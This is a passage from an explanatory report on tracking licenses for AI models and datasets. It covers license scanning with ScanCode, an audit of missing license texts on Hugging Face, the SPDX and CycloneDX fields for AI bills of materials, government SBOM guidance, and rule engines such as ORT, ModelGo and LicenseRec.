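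When a component offers a choice of two licenses and Fedora allows only one, its rules also tell packagers to normally record just the allowed license. A program available under `MIT OR LicenseRef-Hippocratic-3.0` would thus appear in Fedora as MIT, and nobody downstream would need to consider the Hippocratic License's human rights clauses.

This policy makes sense for a Linux distribution. Fedora gives its software to anyone and can't find out what they do with it, so it can't promise that a use restriction will be followed. The same kind of list works less well for a company's own products, because the company knows what they are for. The camera maker might satisfy every clause of the Hippocratic License and still have to give up the component, because the list has no entry for "allowed in traffic cameras".

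The opposite error is also possible. Once someone approves `LicenseRef-Llama-4-Community` for one project, an allow list will let it through in the next, whatever that product does. Commercial scanners usually attach their rules to the license name. *SPDX License List Updated to v3.28*, a product notice from the scanner vendor Snyk, says customers can define policies for the newly recognized licenses. Snyk's scanner had been using version 3.20 of the list and reported some licenses as "Unknown" that it can now name.

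### How ScanCode detects a license

Identifiers help only if somebody has written them down correctly. A scanner reads the files themselves. ScanCode compares them with an index of more than 32,000 license texts and variants, according to Jewitt and colleagues, and matches word by word, with several fallback methods for texts that are incomplete or formatted differently. Suppose the camera maker's model folder contains a copy of Meta's policy. ScanCode proceeds roughly as follows:

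1. It extracts the text and normalizes it into a plain sequence of lower-case words, without punctuation or line breaks. A Markdown copy and a plain-text copy now look alike.
2. It searches for exact hits, such as a file identical to a known text, a known short notice, or an SPDX tag.
3. If these leave text unexplained, it selects known licenses that share many words with the file and aligns the two sequences to find the passages they have in common.
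4. It works out the coverage, which is the share of the known text that it found, and a score that also takes into account stray words inside the matched passage. Then it reports the license's key and category.

For the policy, the scan report would give the key `llama-4-license-2025`, the SPDX-style name `LicenseRef-scancode-llama-4-license-2025` and the category "Proprietary Free". The key is misleading because the stored text is the acceptable use policy. The user limit and the naming rule are in the license agreement, so a reviewer who read only this entry would miss both.

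The category is more useful. It separates the two use-restricted texts below from OpenMDW, something neither SPDX column can do:

| License text | Name on the SPDX list | ScanCode's SPDX-style name | ScanCode's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMDW 1.0 | `OpenMDW-1.0` | `LicenseRef-scancode-openmdw-1.0` | Permissive |
| BigScience OpenRAIL-M | none | `LicenseRef-scancode-bigscience-open-rail-m` | Proprietary Free |
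| Llama 4 use policy | none | `LicenseRef-scancode-llama-4-license-2025` | Proprietary Free |

A company can require a lawyer to review anything labeled "Proprietary Free", which would catch both BigScience's license and Meta's policy, but the category doesn't show which uses are forbidden. Even a listed license can have duplicate names, as the first row of the table shows. ScanCode LicenseDB's *OpenMDW License Agreement, version 1.0* gives the text a private name, so a program that compares ScanCode's output with a supplier's record could report a difference where none exists.

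A coverage threshold can miss the removal of an important clause, which matters more for model licenses than for MIT. Researchers often accept a match at 90% coverage. The stored Llama 4 policy is roughly 750 words long, and the paragraph with the European Union exclusion is 68 words. A copy without that paragraph would still cover about 91% of the text and pass.

Added terms can also go undetected. If a publisher takes the complete MIT text and appends a condition, as the makers of some "Modified MIT" models do, the file still covers 100% of the MIT license, but it isn't MIT under SPDX's matching rules. A script that checks only the coverage figure would label it MIT, so a careful reviewer also looks for text the scanner left unmatched.

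### What a scanner finds in a model repository

Developers tend to put a license notice at the top of each source file, so the notice stays with the file when somebody copies it into another project. Weight files consist almost entirely of numbers and normally have no such header, so a person who downloads only the weights gets the valuable part of the model without any license text.

A scanner therefore depends on the text files beside the weights. It can find a LICENSE or NOTICE file, a copy of a use policy and any license text in the model card. It can also read headers in code that the publisher included, but these may mislead. If a repository holds a Python script with an Apache-2.0 header next to weights under the Llama license, and the publisher supplied no Llama text, a scan would correctly report Apache-2.0 for the script but list no other license. A scanner also misses terms behind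 a link and the terms of a parent model that the uploader didn't mention.

### The permissive-washing audit

Jewitt and colleagues ran this kind of scan on a large scale to find out whether models with a permissive label come with the documents that permissive licenses rely on. They use "permissive washing" to mean labeling something as free to use while leaving out the license text and notices.

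The study started with all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face on August 8, 2025, kept those with at least one "like", and added their parent models. It then looked for complete chains from a training dataset to a model to an application on GitHub. To confirm that an application used a model, it parsed the application's Python code and checked it against 8,968 known ways of loading a model. This left 124,278 chains. In 28,724 of them, the dataset, model and application each had an MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause label.

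For each item in those chains, they ran ScanCode on the README and on files whose names suggest licensing content. They counted the license text as present if coverage was at least 90%, and the copyright notice as present if ScanCode found a statement naming a rights holder.

| Item with a permissive label | Number | Has license text | Has copyright notice | Has both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
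| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GitHub applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

95.8% of the models lacked the text of the license named on their label. Even among 462 datasets and models from the 15 most-followed verified organizations, only seven had both documents. One popular text-embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has an Apache-2.0 label but no license text, and 907 applications in the study's data depend on it. Google's bert-base-uncased includes the license text but names no copyright holder.

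Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the platforms' designs explain much of the gap. GitHub presents a project as a tree of files, and putting a LICENSE file at the top is a long-standing custom. Hugging Face presents a model card with a license field, and uploaders may feel they have finished once they fill it in. This explanation is plausible and fits the contrast between the two sites, but the study didn't test it, and people who upload models may also differ from people who publish applications. Ordinary software registries are much closer to GitHub than to Hugging Face. Earlier research cited in the paper found incomplete licensing in 7% to 15% of packages in three large registries.

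The scan could have missed license texts stored under unusual file names, so the team compared its method with full scans of 1,089 repositories. In 93.6% of them, the file-name method found at least one of the licenses that the full scan found. For models the figure was 97.8%, and the remaining 2.2% is too small to explain why 95.8% of models had no license text.

The 93.6% reflects how well the team chose files to scan. Because ScanCode produced both sets of results, the figure doesn't measure how often ScanCode names the wrong license or misses a license text. Language models might do better than word matching on reworded notices. Jewitt and colleagues propose using them to trace copyright notices into later products but leave that to future work.

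The sample also comes only from the 7.1% of Hugging Face models that declare their training data, because the study needed that declaration to build its chains. Other models may be better or worse documented. The audit covers only three permissive licenses, so it gives no compliance rate for RAILs or the Llama license.

The paper's legal argument goes further than its numbers support. It argues that when the license text or notice is missing, reuse may fall outside the license, so ordinary copyright applies and only the owner has permission. But the duty to pass on the license text applies to people who redistribute somebody else's work. A company that releases its own model under Apache-2.0 without including the text doesn't breach its own license, while someone who uploads a fine-tuned copy of that model without the text may well be in breach. The audit counts both cases as noncompliant,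 so the 3.2% figure is best read as the share of models that come with complete paperwork.

If a model's license text is missing but its label is `apache-2.0`, the next developer can fetch the exact, agreed text from the SPDX list and include it. A missing copyright line is harder to replace, since only the publisher knows who holds the rights. If the label is "other" with a link to custom terms, the next developer can copy only what the link shows that day, which may differ from what the publisher posted when it released the model.

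## Listing components: software and AI bills of materials

Once a company knows a component's license, it records the license in a software bill of materials (SBOM), beside the component's name and version. Tools compile most of the SBOM for ordinary software from files that developers already keep. The SBOM standards now have fields for models and datasets too, but tools can fill in only what publishers have declared, and most declare little.

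### How tools produce an SBOM

The current baseline is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published in July with 17 partner agencies. It has nine fields about the SBOM itself, such as its author and date, and eight about each component:

- name, version and producer
- at least one identifier, such as a package address
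- a hash (a fingerprint computed from the file) and the algorithm that produced it
- the license
- its dependency relationships with other components

Two file formats are widely used. One comes from SPDX, the project that also keeps the license list. The other, CycloneDX, comes from the OWASP Foundation, a nonprofit that works on software security.

Much of the data comes from package manifests, files in which developers list the packages their program needs. A package manager reads the manifest, downloads those packages and whatever they need in turn, and often writes the exact versions into a second file, the lockfile. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* names seven phases in which someone can collect data for an SBOM. Three of them matter most to the camera maker from the zlib example:

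- **Before the build**, a tool reads the manifest and learns that the software needs zlib, perhaps without an exact version.
- **During the build**, it records that the package manager fetched version 1.2.13, and from where.
- **After the build**, it analyzes the finished software and may recognize a copy of zlib that no manifest mentioned.

Manifests are fairly reliable because the build depends on them. If a developer forgets to list zlib, the build usually fails, and somebody corrects the manifest without having to think about licenses. Manifests often miss code that a developer has pasted in by hand, which CISA advises listing as if it were a separate internal component.

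### Why manifests leave out parents and training data

A model can run even when its history is missing. Its weights run without the training data, and a fully fine-tuned model runs without its parent's weights, though an adapter still needs them.

The manifest of an application that uses the model has a similar gap. It lists the software library that loads models, but the model is often named only in the program's code, which downloads the weights when it first runs. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that publishers declare training data in metadata tags on Hugging Face, and that an outsider has to search an application's code to learn which model it uses.

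Hashes don't help identify a model's parent either. Fine-tuning or quantizing a model changes the numbers in its files, so the new hash has no visible connection to the original.

CISA's definitions also omit these links. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate, and a model doesn't need its training data to operate. It also lets an SBOM omit non-code files, which a supplier could read as permission to omit the weights, although CISA counts AI systems as components.

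### The SPDX AI profile

Version 3 of the SPDX format can describe a model's origins. The specification that SPDX (2024) published as version 3.0.1 covers models and datasets as well as software. According to SPDX's *Conformance*, it has nine parts, called profiles, of which only the core profile is mandatory. The AI profile describes a model as an "AIPackage", which has the usual software fields, such as version and download location, and 15 more:

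| Field | What it records | Kind of value |
|---|---|---|
| `autonomyType` | whether the system acts without human involvement | yes, no or no assertion |
| `domain` | the field of application | free text |
| `energyConsumption` | energy used in training, fine-tuning and operation | numbers with units |
| `hyperparameter` | training settings | pairs of names and values |
| `informationAboutApplication` | how software uses the model | free text |
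| `informationAboutTraining` | how the training worked | free text |
| `limitation` | known weaknesses | free text |
| `metric` | test results | pairs of names and values |
| `metricDecisionThreshold` | the cutoff applied to a result | pairs of names and values |
| `modelDataPreprocessing` | how the developers prepared the data | free text |
| `modelExplainability` | how to interpret the model's results | free text |
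| `safetyRiskAssessment` | a general product-safety rating | one of four levels |
| `standardCompliance` | the standards the model meets | free text |
| `typeOfModel` | the kind of model | free text |
| `useSensitivePersonalInformation` | whether training or use involves sensitive personal data | yes, no or no assertion |

SPDX records the license separately from these fields, as a relationship between the model's entry and a license expression. SPDX's *AI* profile requires every AIPackage to have exactly one declared license, which is the one the publisher stated, and exactly one concluded license, which is the one the SBOM's author believes applies. SPDX's *Dataset* applies the same rule to datasets.

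A program can check this rule, but a supplier can easily satisfy it without looking at the license, because `NOASSERTION`, which means the supplier makes no claim, counts as a value. A supplier can also avoid the rule by describing the model as ordinary software, since the AI profile is optional.

No field is designed for use restrictions. The nearest is `limitation`, but the example in SPDX's *limitation* is poor accuracy for one demographic group, a technical weakness rather than a legal ban. A supplier could still type "not for critical infrastructure" there, and a person would understand it.

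The `safetyRiskAssessment` field holds a rating from the European Union's method for assessing product safety, according to SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment*. It doesn't record safety conditions in a license, such as NVIDIA's clause that ends a user's rights if they disable a guardrail. Whether a model is rated "low" or "serious", its license might or might not include such a clause.

### The Dataset profile

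The Dataset profile has 13 fields of its own. Seven hold free text:

- `anonymizationMethodUsed`, `dataCollectionProcess` and `dataPreprocessing`, on how people made the dataset
- `datasetNoise` and `knownBias`, on its flaws
- `datasetUpdateMechanism`, on how it changes
- `intendedUse`, on what it is for

Four fields take a value from a fixed list. `datasetType` gives the kind of data, such as images or text, `hasSensitivePersonalInformation` is a yes-or-no field, and `confidentialityLevel` gives one of four levels of secrecy. `datasetAvailability` records how people get the data. One of its values, for a click-through page, means that users had to accept terms before downloading. The last two fields are `datasetSize`, a number, and `sensor`, which describes the measuring equipment.

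The SPDX AI Working Group, which maintains both profiles, lists "licensing and usage restrictions" among the subjects of the Dataset profile. SPDX records the license through two relationships, but the only field for restrictions is `intendedUse`, where the publisher describes suitable uses in its own words. The first release candidate for SPDX 3.1 moves `intendedUse` to the core profile, which should let suppliers use it for models too, but the field is still free text.

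SPDX records a model's history as relationships between entries. `trainedOn` links a model to a dataset, and `descendantOf` can link it to its parent. Each linked model or dataset can have its own entry with two licenses, so a reader could trace a model back through every ancestor in a complete document.

### CycloneDX model cards

CycloneDX puts similar information into a model card inside the component's entry. The fields in the CycloneDX version 1.7 reference fall into three groups, plus an open list of properties:

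| Group | Field | Kind of value |
|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | `approach`: the type of learning, such as supervised | fixed list |
| | `task`, `architectureFamily`, `modelArchitecture` | free text |
| | `datasets` | descriptions, or links to other entries |
| | `inputs`, `outputs`: data formats | free text |
| Quantitative analysis | `performanceMetrics` | names and values, with confidence intervals |
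| | `graphics` | images with captions |
| Considerations | `users`, `useCases`: intended users and uses | free text |
| | `technicalLimitations`, `performanceTradeoffs` | free text |
| | `ethicalConsiderations`: a risk and how to reduce it | free text |
| | `fairnessAssessments`: groups at risk, benefits, harms | free text |
| | `environmentalConsiderations`: energy use | numbers, units and fixed lists |
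| Other | `properties` | any pair of a name and a value |

CycloneDX records a model's license in the component's `licenses` field, outside the model card. The field accepts a valid SPDX identifier or, for a license that isn't on the SPDX list, a name in free text. The supplier can add a link and the complete license text, and the camera maker can keep its dated copy of Meta's use policy there. Marking a license as declared or concluded is optional. A separate `licenses` field near the top of the file covers the bill of materials itself, so a script that reads that field by mistake could report the wrong license for the model.

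The closest field for use restrictions is `useCases`, which describes intended uses and has no counterpart for forbidden ones. For safety conditions, a supplier could describe the guardrail under `ethicalConsiderations` as the way to reduce a risk. CycloneDX also has a `declarations` section for claims that a component meets a standard, with evidence attached. A company could write its own one-line standard ("the original guardrail is active") and attach test results, but no program could tell from this that losing the guardrail would also end the license.

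The two formats handle the main terms as follows:

| Information | SPDX 3.0.1 | CycloneDX 1.7 | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | declared and concluded relationships | `licenses` | whether a name is on the SPDX list |
| Use restriction | `limitation`, or `intendedUse` for datasets | `useCases`, `properties` | only whether there is text |
| Safety condition | `limitation` | `ethicalConsiderations`, `declarations` | whether there is text or evidence |
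| Parent model | `descendantOf` | `pedigree` | whether the link leads to an entry |
| Training data | `trainedOn` | `datasets` | whether the link leads to an entry |

Companies can add their own fields for information the standards lack, using SPDX's Extension profile or CycloneDX's `properties`. The camera maker and a supplier could agree on a "forbidden use" field and a list of purpose codes for it. Such fields work only between parties who have agreed on their meaning, and other companies' tools would ignore them.

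### A sample entry for a fine-tuned model

Suppose the camera maker downloads a model that somebody else fine-tuned from Llama 4. The uploader labeled it `apache-2.0` but named the Llama model as its parent. The camera maker's entry in SPDX format might look like this, leaving out the creation details and some identifiers that a complete file needs:

```json
[
  { "type": "ai_AIPackage",
    "spdxId": "urn:example:street-captioner",
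    "name": "street-captioner",
    "software_packageVersion": "1.0",
    "software_primaryPurpose": "model",
    "ai_domain": ["image description"],
    "ai_limitation": "Inaccurate at night. Not for operating critical infrastructure." },

  { "type": "simplelicensing_LicenseExpression",
    "spdxId": "urn:example:uploader-label",
    "simplelicensing_licenseExpression": "Apache-2.0" },

  { "type": "simplelicensing_LicenseExpression",
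    "spdxId": "urn:example:meta-terms",
    "simplelicensing_licenseExpression":
      "LicenseRef-Llama-4-Community WITH AdditionRef-Llama-4-Use-Policy" },

  { "type": "Relationship", "relationshipType": "hasDeclaredLicense",
    "from": "urn:example:street-captioner", "to": ["urn:example:uploader-label"] },

  { "type": "Relationship", "relationshipType": "hasConcludedLicense",
    "from": "urn:example:street-captioner", "to": ["urn:example:meta-terms"] },

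  { "type": "Relationship", "relationshipType": "descendantOf",
    "from": "urn:example:street-captioner", "to": ["urn:example:llama-4"] },

  { "type": "Relationship", "relationshipType": "trainedOn",
    "from": "urn:example:street-captioner", "to": ["urn:example:street-photos"] }
]
```

A program can compare the two license relationships, find that they differ, and send the entry to a lawyer without interpreting either license.

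The entry would still pass the AI profile's license rule without its last two relationships, because the rule doesn't cover parent models or training data. It would also pass if a less careful reviewer copied the uploader's label into both license relationships. The ban on use in critical infrastructure is in the same field as a remark about night images, and a program can't tell that the company could lose its license by violating the ban.

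### What governments ask for

License information has recently become a standard part of government guidance on SBOMs. The US government's first list of minimum elements, from 2021, didn't include it. CISA added a Component License field in the July 2026 version, explaining that this helps organizations manage the risk of copyright claims. Under the new version, suppliers should give SPDX identifiers where possible and otherwise point to the full terms, for example with a link. If they don't know the license, they should say so.

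The field should also include "information about the existence of proprietary license conditions". For a Llama model, the customer would learn from this that Meta has set special terms, but not what Meta forbids. CISA describes its list as guidance that creates no new requirements.

CISA said in 2023 that SBOMs should cover AI models and the data behind them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). But the 2026 list adds no fields specific to AI. For those, CISA refers readers to a separate set of minimum elements that members of the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May.

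The G7 list has seven groups of fields, for the SBOM itself, the system, its models, its datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Both models and datasets have a license field, which can link to the license document. Unlike CISA's definition, the G7's definition of a dependency includes a component that is "largely derived" from another, so a fine-tuned model's parent counts as a dependency. The model's description should also name its predecessor.

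The G7 list has no field for forbidden uses, but it has one for the system's area of application, with healthcare and finance among the examples. A reviewer could compare this field with the license. If the license bans medical advice and the field reads "healthcare", the product needs a closer look. The security fields can help in the same way with a guardrail clause, since their examples include filters on a model's inputs and outputs. A person would have to make both comparisons, because the fields hold descriptions and the license terms are in another document.

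The G7 elements aren't mandatory either. The group also considered a field for how autonomously a system acts, and decided against it.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, is binding law. Its main duties apply from December 2027. Manufacturers of products with digital elements, such as the security camera, must include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The SBOM must cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, but the act's text doesn't mention licenses, so a camera maker could meet the requirement with a list that contains no license information.

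### How complete the documents are

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reviews studies that found problems with the completeness of SBOMs and the tools that generate them, even for ordinary software. CISA is more optimistic and writes that SBOM data has improved enough since 2021 for recipients to expect it to be accurate.

AI bills of materials (AI BOMs) extend SBOMs to models and datasets. Erfan and colleagues measured the completeness of AI BOMs generated for 97,940 Hugging Face models, which were all those with more than 100 downloads among 2.9 million model records. They used a free OWASP generator that reads a model's public page, writes a CycloneDX file, and gives it a completeness score out of 100. The average score was 54.3, and the highest was 68.7.

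| Field | Share of AI BOMs that contain it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and identifier | 100% |
| License | 73.1% |
| Training or other datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Ethical considerations | 0% |

The license figure is much higher than for Hugging Face as a whole, where most models carry no license. People evidently tend to download models that have a license label. Still, 26,300 of these fairly popular models had none, and fewer than a third of the files named both a license and a dataset. The license figure also counts any entry in the field, whether or not it is correct.

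The overall score gives little information about licenses. Every file earned the full 20 points for required fields, such as a serial number, that the generator fills in itself. The published category scores imply that a missing license lowers a model's score by only about three points, before any penalty. Nearly every file also had a description, but only 211 had one more meaningful than placeholder text.

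The top scorers included compressed copies of Llama and Gemma models, some from families whose publishers restrict their use. No file had an entry for intended use, so a reviewer had nothing in that field to compare with those restrictions, even in the best-scoring files.

The zeros probably result more from how the generator works than from what publishers document. The test metrics field was also at 0%, yet many publishers report test results. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, examined 456,545 Hugging Face projects from June 2024 and found that about 15.9% documented an evaluation and 2.2% documented risks. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts data may affect which fields appear. Better software could therefore raise some of these numbers without any change in the model cards.

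It couldn't do the same for undocumented risks. Chakraborti and colleagues also looked at 789 models from a popular leaderboard and found that the higher-performing ones were less likely to come with documentation of their risks and limitations.

Training data is the largest gap. The 39.4% in the table is well above the 7.1% of all Hugging Face models that declare theirs, partly because the table covers frequently downloaded models. A smaller test of another generator, ALOHA, on 312 models also found incomplete metadata and inconsistent model cards.

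### Whether tools can fill in the chain

In a July 2026 study that follows licenses from datasets to applications, Jewitt and colleagues conclude that the SPDX and CycloneDX profiles can represent the full chain, "but nothing populates them automatically". The profiles can represent the components and their licenses. A company can link an application to a model, the model to its parent, and both models to their datasets. But the profiles can record use restrictions only as names, links or free text.

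The second half is a little too strong, because the OWASP generator and ALOHA already fill in many fields from Hugging Face pages. In February, Bennet (2026) presented a demonstration tool in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*. It draws on Hugging Face, GitHub and user guides to produce AI and dataset BOMs, and flags conflicts between sources, including over licenses. In October, SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) introduced Pitloom, which generates SBOMs for Python applications and AI models from the manifests that Python build tools use and the metadata inside common model file formats.

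These tools save a lot of typing, but they work from what publishers have already written. If a publisher never named the training data, Pitloom can't extract that information from the weights file, and the demonstration tool has no second source to compare. The finding by Jewitt and colleagues therefore still holds for the part of the chain that matters most to a license review.

A better time to collect the information is during training, when the data and any parent model must be present. AIBoMGen, another tool that Erfan and colleagues describe, creates a signed AI BOM as the model trains, recording the datasets, software environment and hashes. This is the closest equivalent to an SBOM made during a software build, and a company that fine-tunes its own models could adopt the practice today.

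An AI bill of materials for a fine-tuned model would accurately record the parent model and the new data, but the parent's training data would still be missing unless the parent's publisher had listed it too.

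## Turning license text into rules a machine can check

A bill of materials names each component's license but not what that license requires, so a company also needs data that links licenses to obligations. Lawyers and engineers have built such data for common open source licenses, and researchers have started to do the same for model licenses. Duties to include a notice or publish source code are fairly easy to turn into rules. A use restriction can also become a rule, but a program can't apply it until someone enters what the product is for.

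### The parts of an obligation

A machine-readable obligation has four parts: the trigger that brings it into force, the party who must act, the action, and the object of the action.

| Term | Trigger | Who must act | Action | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPL-2.0: source code | distributing the program | the distributor | provide | the source code |
| Llama 4: attribution | distributing a product that contains the model | the distributor | display | "Built with Llama" |
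| Llama 4: infrastructure ban | any use | the licensee, and anyone it allows to use the model | avoid | operating critical infrastructure |

The Open Source Automation Development Lab (OSADL), a German cooperative, maintains a public collection of obligations in this form. OSADL's *Open Source License Checklists* uses a small fixed vocabulary. `YOU MUST` marks a duty and `YOU MUST NOT` a prohibition. `USE CASE` introduces an option that the licensee can choose, such as shipping source code, and `IF` introduces a condition that a particular product meets. The zlib license would look roughly like this:

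```
YOU MUST NOT Misrepresent Origin
USE CASE Source code delivery
    YOU MUST Forward Notice
    IF Source code modification
        YOU MUST Mark Altered version
```

The party who must act is always "you", the company that ships the product. OSADL publishes the checklists as JSON, a data format that other programs can import. OSADL can also merge the checklists of several licenses, listing each shared duty once and noting which licenses it came from.

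Writing a checklist means choosing an interpretation. *Open Source License Obligations Checklists* (Emde and Jaeger, 2017), the plan that started the project, discusses the GPL-2.0 rule that modified files must carry notices of the change and its date. Read literally, the rule requires a new header line each time someone edits a file. Developers today usually rely on a version control system such as git, which records the date and author of every change. Emde and Jaeger think this probably serves the license's purpose better, but warn that a copyright holder who insists on the wording could still claim infringement.

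Any tool that imports a license checklist also imports the checklist author's interpretation of the license. So Emde and Jaeger wanted lawyers from several countries to agree on the texts. The SPDX project prefers not to interpret licenses.

OSADL's vocabulary could probably express Meta's infrastructure ban as `YOU MUST NOT Operate Critical infrastructure`. But OSADL accepts only licenses that grant unrestricted use, so the Llama license and the RAILs don't qualify. The checklists are also written for companies that convey a product to customers, so they don't cover purely internal use of a model.

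### Combining the rules with facts about a product

To comply with a license, a company has to know which software it has, which license applies and how to interpret it, and how the company is using the software, according to the compliance handbook of FINOS, an open source foundation for the financial industry. A policy engine is a program that combines this information. In outline:

```
for each component in the bill of materials:
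    for each rule attached to its license:
        if the rule's trigger does not match the product:
            skip the rule
        else if the product record lacks the fact the rule needs:
            report UNKNOWN
        else if the fact satisfies the rule:
            report PASS
        else:
            report FAIL
```

Suppose the camera maker's software contains a Llama 4 model. The rule about the "Notice" file applies because the company distributes the model, and the engine can look for the file in the package. The infrastructure rule applies to any use, and checking it requires knowing the camera's purpose. If nobody has recorded the purpose, the engine returns UNKNOWN. If a product manager has entered "traffic monitoring", someone still has to decide whether that counts as operating critical infrastructure before the engine can return PASS or FAIL.

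The OSS Review Toolkit (ORT) is an open source program that collects a project's dependencies, scans them for licenses and tests the results against rules. ORT's *License Classifications* describes a file in which a company defines its own categories, such as "copyleft", and assigns SPDX identifiers to them. ORT reads the company's rules from a separate script, and these rules can raise an error when a copyleft component appears in a closed product. The categories also determine which licenses go into the NOTICE file and which need a written offer of source code.

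ORT's license categories have no built-in meaning, so a company could create one called "use-restricted", put the Llama license in it, and write a rule that stops a release until a lawyer has approved that particular product. This would take an afternoon and would keep one project's approval from carrying over to the next, as it does with allow lists.

The engine can give wrong results if licenses are misclassified. ORT's example file lists the JSON License as "permissive", although that license adds that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". The file also lists the Python Software Foundation's license as "strong-copyleft", although it has no copyleft clause. A company that copied the file without checking it would miss a very vague use restriction and raise false alarms about Python code.

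ORT can at least flag licenses that nobody has classified. Its report on one of the Eclipse Foundation's own projects included a warning about a `LicenseRef` name that the foundation's file didn't cover, with advice to classify the license as "either approved or restricted". Under that scheme, a reviewer can't approve a model for customer support but refuse it for hiring.

Hermine, another open source tool, pays more attention to how a company uses a component. Toussaint and Moulin, in *Hermine*, a conference talk, describe how it lists obligations according to the technical and business context. inno3's *Legal OW2 Hermine v0.3* (2023) gives five checks on a bill of materials:

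- Every component has a valid SPDX license expression.
- Each `AND` in an expression really is an `AND`, and somebody didn't write it where the author offered a choice.
- Someone has decided how the company exploits each component.
- Someone has chosen a license wherever the author offers several.
- The legal department has reviewed every license.

A person already has to fill in how the company exploits each component, so that check is a natural place to ask about purpose too.

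### Compatibility matrices

A company that combines components under different licenses in one product needs to know whether it can satisfy all the licenses at once. Compatibility matrices show which pairs of licenses are compatible. In the matrix that OSADL publishes, each row is the license of the combined work and each column is the license of a component.

OSADL assumes that two licenses are compatible if one of them expressly allows the combination or if neither has a copyleft clause. A copyleft license can also cover a work that includes a part under a non-copyleft license, as long as the part's license adds no obligation that the copyleft license forbids. Two different copyleft licenses are incompatible unless one of them expressly allows the combination. OSADL separately marks pairs that become compatible only if the company switches to a later version of a license.

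The same reasoning applies to a model. Emde and Jaeger's draft checklist for GPL-2.0 contains the line `YOU MUST NOT Restrict Usage`, while OpenRAIL-M requires anyone who shares the model to pass on its 13 use restrictions. No one can obey both in a single combined work, so the licenses are incompatible.

OpenRAIL-M and MIT are harder to classify. Neither has a copyleft clause in the usual sense, so they would be compatible under the general rule, and a company can comply with both. But a developer might read "compatible" as permission to release the whole work under MIT and drop the bans, which OpenRAIL-M forbids. A yes-or-no cell can't record the condition that the customer contract must include the 13 bans.

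### ModelGo: rules for fine-tuning and merging

The obligations on a model also depend on how its developer reused the parent models and training data. Duan, Li and He (2024), in *ModelGo*, built a tool that takes this into account and tried it on five cases of model reuse. The tool keeps license terms in one structured file and the dependency rules for each method of reuse in another, according to the project's public code page (Xtra-Computing, *ModelGo*, 2023).

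Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!*, describe a successor, MG Analyzer. It works in four steps:

1. The user describes the workflow in a short Python program: each model, dataset and piece of code, its license, and what the developer does with it.
2. The tool works out which results contain parts of which originals.
3. It applies the rules of each original's license to decide whether the result counts as a derivative and which license the result may have.
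4. It compares the rights that each action needs with the rights that the license grants, and reports any problems.

Licenses use many words for similar actions, so MG Analyzer translates them into its own set, based on how much of the original ends up in the result:

| What the developer does | MG Analyzer's action | What the result contains |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes a model | Modify | a significant part of the original, and the change can be undone |
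| Merges the weights of several models | Amalgamate | parts of the originals, which nobody can separate again |
| Joins whole models in a "mixture of experts" | Combine | the entire original |
| Trains a new model to imitate another | Distill | nothing of the original, but it performs similarly |
| Produces text or images with the model | Generate | nothing of the original |

One encoded GPL-3.0 rule applies when a developer uses Combine on code and the result is also code. The result is then a derivative and needs a GPL-compatible license. Anyone who publishes it must include the license, keep the notices, disclose the source, state the changes, and add no terms that conflict with the GPL's freedoms.

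Under a strict reading, this rule would never apply to a model, because weights aren't code. MG Analyzer can optionally treat weights and training text as source code. The aim is to report every legal risk under any plausible interpretation, so some warnings will concern duties that a court might not recognize.

Duan and colleagues tested how well familiar licenses protect a model. When they combined an AGPL model with a GPL model and offered the result as a paid service, the tool warned that they must disclose the source. It gave no such warning when they instead sold text generated by the combined model. It also gave none when they offered the AGPL model alone and unmodified, because the AGPL's duty to network users applies only to modified versions. Two Creative Commons licenses that ban commercial use likewise blocked the paid service but not the sale of generated text.

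MG Analyzer can produce 22 kinds of message (four notices, eight warnings and ten errors). A use restriction produces only a warning that the user must comply with it. The workflow description records whether a company will sell the result, share it or keep it internal, but not what the result is for, so the tool cannot check whether the restriction is met.

The warning is still useful when the restriction comes from far up the chain. Duan and colleagues analyzed SmolLM-360M-Instruct, a small model whose fine-tuning data included conversations generated by Llama 3.1. The tool reported six notices and six warnings, and one warning traced the Llama use restrictions to that dataset. Those restrictions don't appear in the model cards for the dataset or SmolLM. As Duan and colleagues acknowledge, it is uncertain whether the restrictions bind SmolLM's users, because lawyers disagree about whether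 training on another model's outputs creates a derivative of that model.

Rules also have to match the exact license version. One of the errors MG Analyzer reports covers the ban in Llama 2 and Llama 3 on using outputs to improve other language models. *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2025) quotes this clause from the Llama 3 license. Llama 4 has only a naming rule for such use, so applying the older rule to it would produce a false error.

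The main limitation is that the user has to describe the workflow accurately, and gaps in Hugging Face's ancestry data make it hard to check the whole platform this way. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) puts license rules into an interactive map of model ancestry, so an analyst can trace a conflict through several generations, but the map still needs a source of data on which models derive from which.

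### What the 86.4% measures

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, built a rule engine called LicenseRec to audit datasets, models and applications. They started with OSADL's compatibility matrix, added Creative Commons' official rules, and then went through by hand the licenses written for AI models. The engine covers almost 200 clauses.

The engine treats each license term as a permission, a duty or a prohibition. Two licenses conflict when one requires something that the other prohibits. When LicenseRec finds a conflict between an application and its components, it looks for a better license for the application:

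1. For each component, it lists the licenses that the application could have.
2. It keeps only the licenses that appear on every list. If there are none, it reports that the conflict can't be resolved.
3. It removes licenses that aren't on an approved list, ranks the rest by how often developers use them, and suggests up to five in each category.

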